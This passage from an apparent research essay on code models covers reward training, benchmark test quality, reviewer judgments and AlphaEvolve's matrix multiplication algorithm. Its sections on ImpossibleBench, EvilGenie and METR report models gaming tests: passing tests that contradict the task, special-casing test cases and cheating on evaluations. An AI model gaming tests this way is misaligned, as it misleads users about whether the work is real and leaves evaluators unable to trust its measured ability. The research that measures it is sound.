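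The formula doesn't explain why a model would lose the ability to solve some problems, because it never lowers the probability of code that earns the full reward. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions how often such losses happen. For most of the nine public reward-trained models studied, the starting model appeared to overtake the trained one as the number of attempts increased. Only one of these reversals was statistically significant, by a narrow margin, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of statistical tests.

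The result can also depend on the length limit for answers. On 542 short Python problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, two reward-trained models did better than their starting model in a single attempt, and Yang found no significant reversal with more attempts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 64. The shorter limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with half of the starting model's.

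Some of the losses are real, though. On 1,060 competition maths problems with a generous limit, two small models fell behind their starting models after between 11 and 63 attempts, while two larger ones showed no clear loss. Before training, one of the small models solved two of the problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other, although under the formula it should have improved equally on both. Yang traces the overall loss to 2% to 3% of problems, on which the trained model settled on a single wrong answer, often the starting model's most frequent answer. Reward training seems to have made a typical mistake more common on these problems.

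The clearest evidence for new abilities in code comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They turned a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a small new programming language, so no model could have seen programs in it. In one set of problems, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape of colours contains a certain sequence. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

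Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement, because every program got zero. Sun and colleagues therefore started by rewarding the share of tests each program passed, and then switched to rewarding only programs that passed them all. For about 450 further steps, fewer than 1% of programs did so. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all of the test problems.

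This doesn't by itself refute the view that training only strengthens what is already there, because failing 128 times doesn't prove that the probability was zero. Across 100 test problems, no success in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,300. But the partial rewards did more than amplify one rare program. Each stage starts from the model that the last one produced, so the "old probability" in the formula changes from stage to stage. A solution that began at one in 100,000 might reach 0.5% by the end of the first stage, and multiplying its odds by 148 would then raise its probability to 43%. Training can therefore select among existing outputs at every stage and still end with programs that the original model would practically never have written.

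In related experiments, models handled harder versions of the problems they had trained on and new combinations of them, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a longer training run whose developers reported gains on puzzles that the starting model did badly on. The ProRL model is one of the two small models that did worse in Yang's maths test, so longer training may extend what a model can do in one area while narrowing it in another. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) added up the results for each benchmark and found that more questions lost a verified solution through reward training than gained one.

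Agents could benefit more, because they can combine steps in ways that repeated single answers can't. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on questions that required one search to find out what to search for next. On 100 test questions, with 64 attempts at each, the trained agent solved five that the starting model couldn't and failed one that the starting model solved. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the task was answering questions, not programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that most of a coding agent's failures before reward training were close to success. Its 83 failed runs on one benchmark passed a median of 86% of the tests for the new requirement, and 84% of those runs broke no existing test. An agent like this would solve many more tasks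 just by becoming more reliable.

Training on chosen examples can achieve as much as training with test rewards, or more. *LUMOS* (2026) compares OLMo2 models trained on chosen examples with versions also trained with test rewards, and finds that the rewards don't consistently improve results on code. For the 13-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, rewards raised pass@1 from 44.8% to 45.3% but lowered pass@8 from 59.0% to 54.4%. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's maths solutions solved more problems than its base model at any number of attempts. Those solutions included some that the smaller model might never have found itself. In Zhai's experiment, by contrast, training on expert examples reduced the number of two-step questions the agent could solve from 77 to 73.

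### Passing the tests against the user's intent

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests that contradict the task description. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that some expected one wrong result and others demanded two incompatible results for the same input. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it. A model that did so would score zero, so every pass counts as a violation of the user's stated intent.

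GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects where one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the time on short contest problems with the same kind of change. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although the newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table shows how much the pass rates (in percent) for incompatible tests depended on the instructions.

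| Tasks | Model | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | GPT-5 | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 92 | 1 |
| Contest problems | o3 | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | over 85 | 33 |
| Software projects | GPT-5 | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 66 | 54 |
| Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 55 | 50 |
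| Software projects | GPT-5 | Option to hand the task to a person | 54 | 9 |
| Software projects | o3 | Option to hand the task to a person | 49 | 12 |

The loosest instruction was to pass all the tests, which makes the user's intent less clear. But the rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% when the instruction was only to write a function that matched the description. Claude Opus 4.1 used the option to hand over the task much less than the two OpenAI models did.

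Tests that contradict the description are an extreme case. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, most with sound tests, and the chance to exploit the tests. On the 145 clear problems, it found explicit exploitation in 0.7% of cases for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 and for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 2.1% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. It separately counted programs that handled many test cases without solving the general problem, which made up 20.7% of Claude Code's results and almost none of the other agents'.

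The remaining nine problems were ambiguous because their tests accepted only one of several right answers or broke the rules in the description. The agents exploited the tests in four, three and two of these problems respectively. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference from the clear problems is large. Gabor and colleagues saw no overall trend over time across a wider set of models. Exploitation rates fell with newer Anthropic reasoning models, though this may only mean that exploitation had moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

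For one recent model, test exploitation made a standard measure of ability almost unusable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a software task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had exploited the evaluation or broken the task's rules:

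| Treatment of these runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program, and noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

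Imitation alone doesn't explain these results well. Public code does contain programs that satisfy a test without doing the task, but a programmer who reads a clear description and a test that contradicts it presumably wouldn't write such a program three times out of four. A model that predicted typical code would usually write the described function and fail the test. If rewards shaped the behaviour, exploitation should be most common where honest code can't earn the reward, as in the area function with the wrong test. The difference between clear and ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* fits this, as does a smaller effect in *ImpossibleBench*, where letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average exploitation rate from 33% to 38%.

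But a defender of the prediction view could reply that an agent that keeps failing tests is in an unusual context, like that of a programmer who has to get the tests to pass by any means. Some programmers would cheat in that situation. Neither benchmark compares the same model before and after reward training, which would be the direct way to settle this.

Imitation and reward may also work together. *SpecBench* (2026) cites the Countdown-Code experiment, in which cheating in 1% of the examples chosen for imitation led to severe test exploitation once reward training began. As in the formula, the examples give the behaviour some probability, and the reward multiplies it. Developers who filter a model's own programs by test results could introduce such examples by accident, since programs that exploit the tests also pass the filter.

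### A predicted author or a rewarded behaviour?

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, published under the name Janus, argues that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, and that a goal appearing in the text belongs to a simulated character and not to the model. On this view, as in the persona account of Marks and colleagues, later training changes which character the model is likely to simulate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* supports this reading with the result of Korbak and colleagues. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so the trained model predicts as the old model would if given evidence that its answer would be highly rewarded. That evidence is nearly conclusive when β is small and weak when β is large.

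In the invented population of careful and careless authors, seeing one clean function lowered the probability that the author was careless from 30% to 21.3%. With a reward for bug-free code and a very small β, the formula gives almost the same result, because it removes nearly all the buggy functions and 21.3% of the bug-free ones come from careless authors. On this account, post-training replaces the average author with one who tends to write what earns rewards.

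Korbak and colleagues also argue from practice that reward training succeeds because of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original predictions. Without the penalty, reward training can make a language model's output repetitive and less fluent, while methods that only bring the model closer to a target distribution work well even when they don't maximise a reward. o1 is still sensitive to the probability of the answer, which also suggests that the original predictions survive reward training. The large effect of instructions in *ImpossibleBench* is consistent with this too, since a predictor's output should depend on evidence about what kind of answer belongs in the context.

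The rival position is that the reward is now a better guide to what the model will write than the training text is. The Bayesian reading depends on a penalty, which developers often make very weak or leave out. With β = 0.001, the formula multiplies the probability of rewarded code by exp(1000), so almost any program the model could write would become nearly certain if it alone earned the reward. The starting model then matters mainly because it determines which programs come up during training. Calling the result a prediction of "an author who passes the tests" adds little, because any rewarded behaviour could be described that way. The programs in the invented robot language also had no human authors to imitate.

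Both positions describe the same probabilities, so the formula can't be used to choose between them, but it shows where each is more useful. In the example with β = 0.2, the reward explains why the share of correct code rises from 2% to 75%, and the starting model explains why the familiar solution remains 19 times as probable as the unusual one. What the developers rewarded is the better guide to whether a trained model's code will pass a given test. For the choice of library, the structure of the code and other things the tests don't check, typical code should remain the better guide, unless raters or chosen examples have changed those too.

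Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on different collections of code, so that they learn different habits, and then giving both the same rewards. If both copies then passed the tests but their programs still differed in those habits, the starting predictions would have survived. If the programs became alike, the rewards would be the better explanation. The position that stresses characters also predicts that training that rewards exploiting tests should affect behaviour in tasks without tests, because the model would have learned about an author as well as a way to pass. The fine-tuning experiments with insecure code that Marks and colleagues cite found such a spread, but they used chosen examples rather than rewards.

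## When is correct code judged wrong because nobody expected it?

Tests decide which programs earn a reward in training and which models lead a benchmark, so it matters which correct programs they reject. Suppose the request is for a function `parse_age(text)` that turns text into a whole number and raises a `ValueError` if the number is negative. Here are two solutions:

```python
def parse_age(text):
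    age = int(text)
    if age < 0:
        raise ValueError("age cannot be negative")
    return age
```

```python
def parse_age(text):
    if (age := int(text)) >= 0:
        return age
    raise ValueError(f"negative age: {age}")
```

And here is the test:

```python
def test_negative_age():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="cannot be negative"):
        parse_age("-3")
```

Both functions do what was requested, but only the first passes, because the test checks the error message for words that weren't in the request. The second is unexpected only in that the test's author didn't foresee it.

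### Matching a reference solution

The cheapest way to score code is to compare its text with a reference solution. Exact match accepts only identical text, and a measure called BLEU counts how many tokens the two texts share. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, also use edit similarity:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

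Suppose the reference code for a rectangle's area is `return w * h`, which has 12 characters. The correct answer `return h * w` needs two edits to match it and scores 0.83, while the wrong answer `return w + h` needs only one and scores 0.92.

Here the expected code is the reference, a single example of what somebody once wrote. A model that predicts human code well should score well against it whether or not the model's code works. Dibia and colleagues expect few correct programs to look very different from the reference, because programmers prefer conventional code and models learn the same conventions. This suggests that typical code will get a fair score, but a correct program that is unusual could still score badly.

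Exact-match scoring often rejects correct code because its text differs from the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches (changes to existing code), in which 45, about a quarter, differed from the developers' own patches. Some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. In the calibration study of GPT-3.5, about half of the line completions that passed their tests differed from the original line.

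A judge can also run the reference and the new program on the same inputs and compare the results. Differences in how the code is written then don't matter, but two correct programs may still give different results for an input the request doesn't cover. Wu, Feng and colleagues therefore treat a difference in behavior as a reason to recheck the requirement, not as proof of a bug.

### Tests written for one particular fix

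SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's files and a description of the problem, usually a GitHub issue, and has to change the code. The change is then judged by hidden tests taken from the original fix. The developers who wrote them mostly wanted to confirm that one fix, not to accept every fix that works. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tests by selecting the 500 problems from 1,699, each reviewed by three experts.

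OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. They enforced details of the implementation and so rejected many correct solutions.
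- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for functions that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various defects that fitted neither description.

In one example of a test that was too narrow, the issue asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to show type hints. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that names its helper anything else fails with an import error before the tests can check a diagram. In an example of a test that was too wide, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

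OpenAI reports in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports this only for 54.3%, because it doesn't explain what was wrong with the other 5.1%. OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason for repeated failure, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the full set would be 16.4%.

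OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

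Some of these tasks were flawed because their tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, not because they rejected correct code. This was the problem the engineers cited most often for tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark. In the remaining flawed tasks, which make up 24.7% of the benchmark, the main problem was an overly strict test, a description that omitted something the tests required, or a description that pointed to the wrong behavior.

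Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined every task instead of selecting tasks by failure. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, then judged whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass. The models were to assume that the developer knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both models thought that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

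| Benchmark | Reviewers | Tasks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's engineers | 138 that o3 often failed | 35.5% too narrow, 18.8% too wide, 5.1% other defects |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu's two models | All 500 | 23% overspecified |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI's agents and engineers | 731, after an automated filter | About 30% broken, including weak tests |
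| SWE-bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu's two models | All 731 | 35% overspecified |

Aggarwal and Hu describe a task in which a Django date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what to return. The field already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, and a fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test. The test therefore rejects even a solution that follows the existing convention, not only an odd one.

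On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tended to be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overspecified requirements, then regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Loosening a test can let wrong code through, so the 61% probably includes some wrong patches. The same model had also helped choose the flagged tasks, so it could have misread a description the same way both times.

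A small human review found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. With so few issues, the true rate could still be about 18%. A patch also counted as valid only if the maintainers were willing to add it to their project, which is a stricter standard than Aggarwal and Hu used. Even if the patches that failed a test were wrong, the same test could still reject other solutions that are correct.

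Some flaws in a benchmark can inflate its scores while others deflate them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench to catch wrong patches. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions.

### Passing by guessing what the test expects

An overspecified test does no visible harm if everyone makes the choice it requires. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged four tasks that earlier reviewers had considered fine and that nearly all the top submissions had passed. Each flag concerned a choice that the description left open, such as the order of a list without duplicates or the exact wording of an error message. Aggarwal and Hu count these flags as false alarms, but also suggest that agents generally make the choices these tests require. If so, typical code passes the tests even though they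 may well be overspecified.

Tests that check a choice the task leaves unstated could rank one model above another even when both write only correct code. Suppose two models complete 100 tasks correctly, but the tests for 30 of them accept only one of two valid forms. The accepted form is the one the original programmer used, which is the more common form in 24 of those 30 tasks. A model that always writes the common form passes 94 tasks, while a model that picks either form with equal probability passes 85 on average.

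Audits of failed problems are likely to miss most of these 30 tests. They will mainly find the six in which the original programmer made the less common choice, because models trained on human code tend to fail those. The other 24 also favor one choice over another, but it is the typical one, so models tend to pass and the flaw goes unnoticed.

Results on SWE-bench Pro are indirect evidence that models meet unstated expectations. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By its engineers' count, a model that passed every task except those with strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions would score 75.3%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the excluded tasks, equal to at least 5% of the benchmark.

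Such a model may have made the usual choice or reproduced the original fix from its training data, and the second certainly happens in some cases. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A name like `edit_only` isn't typical of code in general, so a model that supplies it was probably trained on the project's later history.

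In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models one attempt each at 865 short programming tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed 114 of the tasks, and 76 of those came from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 tasks that use external libraries. The complexity of the reference solution explained little of the failure rate in three of the benchmarks, including BigCodeBench-Hard.

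Many failures in BigCodeBench-Hard involved vague descriptions and strict tests. For example, some models had to write a table to a file and used reasonable column names, but the tests required different ones. Sharifloo and colleagues conclude that models could pass such tasks only if their assumptions matched the hidden expectations or their code was flexible enough to work with other assumptions. A model can fail this way without contradicting the request, as in DevIntent, which also has hidden constraints. Sharifloo and colleagues don't report how many of the 76 tasks were unfair in this sense, and they also found real mistakes in many of them.

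Typical code sometimes fails to meet hidden expectations. Llama-3.3-70B failed 101 of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, the fewest of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109, although it did much better than Llama on the other three benchmarks. The eight-task difference could be due to chance. One task asked for code that goes through every address in a network. Claude left out the two addresses that programmers conventionally skip, while Llama included them, as the description required, and passed. Claude's code was typical but wrong by the written specification, so the test didn't reject correct code.

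A familiar pattern can also lead a model to write incorrect code. In one HumanEval task, the program must decide whether deleting some brackets from a string of square brackets could leave a valid string with one pair nested inside another. The six models all wrote the usual code for checking whether brackets are balanced, which doesn't solve this task, so the test correctly rejected it.

When developers use overspecified tests as rewards, they train models to prefer the expected solution. In the earlier example of reward training, both a familiar and an unusual solution passed the tests. The familiar one's probability rose from 1.9% to 71.4%, and the unusual one's rose from 0.1% to 3.8%. If the tests reject the unusual solution even though it is correct, the same formula raises the familiar one to 74.2% and lowers the unusual one from 0.1% to 0.03%.

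### Programmers who value code that fails

Human judges can accept code that tests reject, but they have expectations too. Dibia and colleagues asked 49 programmers at a large technology company to rate code that CodeGen and Codex models had written for HumanEval tasks, and analysed the answers of 46. The programmers saw each task with its tests, a reference solution and the model's code. They judged whether the model's code was equivalent to the reference solution, how useful it would be as a starting point, and how much work it would take to correct.

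The programmers rated 90 (42%) of the 213 programs that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful. They rated only 2 of the 77 programs that passed as less than somewhat useful. Usefulness correlated slightly more strongly with how little work the code needed (0.94) than with whether it seemed correct (0.87). For example, one program for counting even and odd digits failed its tests but needed only a call to Python's `abs` function.

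Most of these programmers were saying that nearly correct code saves time, not that the tests had unfairly rejected correct code. The 42% overstates how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately included many tasks on which the tests and edit similarity disagreed. The reference solution may also have influenced the ratings. To measure effort, the researchers asked how much work it would take to turn the code into a correct solution similar to the human one, so code that already resembled the reference had an advantage.

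Dibia and colleagues propose adding the two scores, with a maximum of 1. In the area example, every correct function that passes its tests gets 1, and the wrong `return w + h` gets 0.92. The sum predicted the programmers' ratings better than the test result alone, with a correlation of 0.70 instead of about 0.62. It never penalises passing code for being unusual, but an unusual program that fails an unfair test still scores lower than one that looks like the reference.

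### Code that users throw away

In real projects, a user can reject code without giving a reason. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them, and traced which of the agents' lines were committed. In the first release (April 2026), 44% of the code that agents wrote was committed. By September, with three times as many sessions, the figure was 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the sample also changed, from 205 projects to 707 and from 85% Claude Code sessions to 69%.

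Most of the remaining 40.6% was code that users deleted before committing, which made up 29.8% of everything the agents wrote. The logs don't show whether this code worked, so the 40.6% doesn't measure how much code was wrongly rejected. A user might delete a correct function because it does something they didn't want, because they changed their mind, or because it looks strange. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 the code didn't come back in any form, so users were rarely just moving or rewording it. The data leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, which makes the survival rate too high.

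Survival doesn't show that code is good either. The survival rate was highest, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code. An automatic scanner found that commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. Users may have kept more of the agent's code in those sessions because it was closer to what they wanted, or because they read less of it.

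### Maintainers who refuse code that passes

Maintainers decide whether to add a finished change to their project. In METR's study, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

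The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, all of which a maintainer had previously approved. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests. This doesn't mean the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review.

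The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, and others broke unrelated code. These are sound reasons, and they show that wrong code had passed the tests. The maintainers refused other patches for poor code quality, for instance because the code was too long or ignored the project's standards. These reasons can be sound too, because a maintainer has to read and change the code later. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

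Reviewers judge code wrong merely because it is unexpected when they reject it for differing from what they would have written, even though it works, follows the project's rules and is no harder to maintain. Such rejections can't be identified from METR's categories, and might be recorded as poor quality. They could explain why reviewers rejected human patches that had previously been accepted, though standards may also have changed since then. In the survey, programmers chose the more predictable of two equivalent expressions 61.9% of the time, which suggests that familiarity has a weak influence.

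Studies of agents' pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub rarely find open distrust, but they cover all kinds of rejected changes, including many that failed their tests.

| Study | Rejected pull requests | Reasons found |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) | 353 | 35.7% visible technical failure, 31.2% workflow, 33.1% no visible reason |
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) | 600 | 23% duplicated another change, 17% failed automatic builds or tests |
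| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) | 92 | Mostly changes in the project or the complexity of the request, 4.4% technical reasons |

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) attributes 0.2% of the agents' rejected changes to reviewers who said they had no confidence in AI-generated code. It also found that agents had written all the changes rejected for being too large to review. Size is a sound reason, since a reviewer can't vouch for code that is too long to check. But a third of the rejections in the first study in the table had no visible reason, so distrust or surprise could be more common than these figures suggest.

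A reviewer with a sound objection can usually name a checkable fault, such as an input that gives the wrong result, a written rule that the code breaks, or a later change that the code makes harder. To measure how much surprise affects reviews, researchers could write pairs of patches that behave identically and follow the same rules, one using a common approach and the other a rare one. Each maintainer would see only one patch from a pair. If maintainers accept the rare patches less often and can't name a checkable fault in them, they are judging the code by how typical it is.

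## Can models write correct code unlike anything people usually write?

On the prediction view, a model can write correct code that few people would write, but only if context, post-training or selection makes that code likely. We can use such code as evidence for or against the view only if we know that it is correct, how far it departs from human code, and how the model came to write it.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that code is correct. For mathematical discoveries made with AI, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* calls for either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies the result. Separate evidence is needed to show that the code differs from what people usually write. Researchers can calculate its surprisal under a separate model, measure its distance from other programs for the same task, or ask experts who know the existing methods. Speed and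 high scores don't show that code is unusual, because changing one constant from 64 to 128 may be enough to make a program faster.

Code can also be unusual without containing a new idea, as with the 24,500-byte Brainfuck program for adding two numbers, and a new algorithm can consist of ordinary lines of code.

### A search guided by scores

In 2023, Google DeepMind built FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a short Python function and a checker scored each version. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first time that language models had helped to discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem by writing code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present its successor, which works in five steps:

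1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks a program from its database, along with others that scored well, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model writes a change to the program.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it, starting with small cases so that bad versions fail cheaply.
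5. The program and its scores go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

The database keeps different kinds of program so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later AlphaEvolve paper, compares the process to natural selection, with the model as the source of variation and the scoring function as the measure of fitness.

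FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, needed millions of samples from its model, and did not improve with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of samples, and works better with stronger models. It produced the results below with two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for most proposals and a more capable one for occasional better proposals.

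### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices. The school method for 2×2 matrices multiplies pairs of numbers eight times. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications, because it multiplies sums of entries. Two of its products are

p₁ = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂

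Adding them cancels the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is one entry of the result. The entries can themselves be matrices, so applying the method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method.

Every algorithm of this kind amounts to a list of numbers. For product i, let uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(b) be the amounts of entries a and b that go into it from the two input matrices, and let wᵢ(c) be the amount of the product that goes into entry c of the result. The algorithm is correct if

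Σᵢ uᵢ(a) × vᵢ(b) × wᵢ(c) = 1 when a × b belongs in c, and 0 otherwise

for every choice of a, b and c. For 4×4 matrices, this makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. They are hard to solve, but a computer can check a proposed solution almost at once.

The language models in AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a solution, rather than writing the solution directly. The starting version used a standard method called Adam to adjust random numbers in small steps, reducing the error in the equations. AlphaEvolve scored each new version by the smallest number of multiplications it achieved and by how many of its random starts reached that number. Before checking a solution, AlphaEvolve rounded the numbers to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that only exact solutions counted. This check could reject a correct algorithm that needs other fractions, such as thirds.

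The search found an algorithm that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Its saving over Strassen's method grows when the algorithm is applied repeatedly. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times, which saves about 12% of the multiplications.

### How new was it?

Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in its setting for 56 years. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1. Novikov and colleagues also note that some methods for ordinary numbers use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

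Kaporin (2024) had already claimed the same number for the same problem. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* reported algorithms with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and 32 for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 one. Both are among the 14 improvements that AlphaEvolve's developers listed a year later. Kaporin reduced the number of equations and solved them with a conventional numerical method. According to a separate check cited in the paper, the 48-multiplication scheme is exact "up to the floating point tolerance". This doesn't establish whether the equations hold exactly, so AlphaEvolve may still have produced the first exact algorithm. But a person with ordinary numerical tools could reach the number 48.

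The models might have seen Kaporin's abstract in training. Knowing that 48 was possible wouldn't have helped much, since an algorithm of this size consists of 2,304 numbers, and the search started from random ones.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then showed, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, that AlphaEvolve's algorithm doesn't need complex numbers. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, the product of UAV⁻¹ and VBW⁻¹ is UABW⁻¹, from which one can recover AB. Each choice of U, V and W therefore turns one algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications. They studied the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's algorithm and found a choice that left only ordinary fractions. They acknowledge in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm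 for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) continues this work.

This algorithm shows why novelty and speed need separate evidence. It uses fewer multiplications but many more additions. In the main version by Dumas and colleagues, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 10.84 × n^2.7925 operations. Strassen's original method takes about 7 × n^2.8074, so the new version needs fewer operations only if n is greater than about 6 trillion. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that takes about 7 × n^2.7925 operations, but the technique behind it speeds up Strassen's method too.

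### What the models contributed

Novikov and colleagues print the changes that turned the starting program into one of the improved search programs in 15 steps. The models replaced Adam with AdamW, a common variant, and made the random starting numbers smaller. They added random noise in several places and a limit on the numbers' size that loosens and tightens in cycles. They also added a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer, but the researchers had asked in the prompt for numbers close to these. The oddest addition, named "hallucination", replaces some of the numbers at random.

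Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, credit it with several original ideas here. They are experts, but they are judging their own system, and most of these techniques are familiar from other machine-learning code, though the combination may well be new. One comment in the new code describes a slight increase in the scale of the starting numbers, but the line that uses the scale multiplies it by 0.2. The process would not have removed this mistake, because the score depended only on what the program found.

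The search program therefore looks much more like typical code than the algorithm it found, in which some products multiply sums of up to 16 matrix entries. The language models proposed changes to the search program, the scores determined which changes were kept, and numerical optimisation produced the algorithm. People supplied the equations, the starting program and the scoring function.

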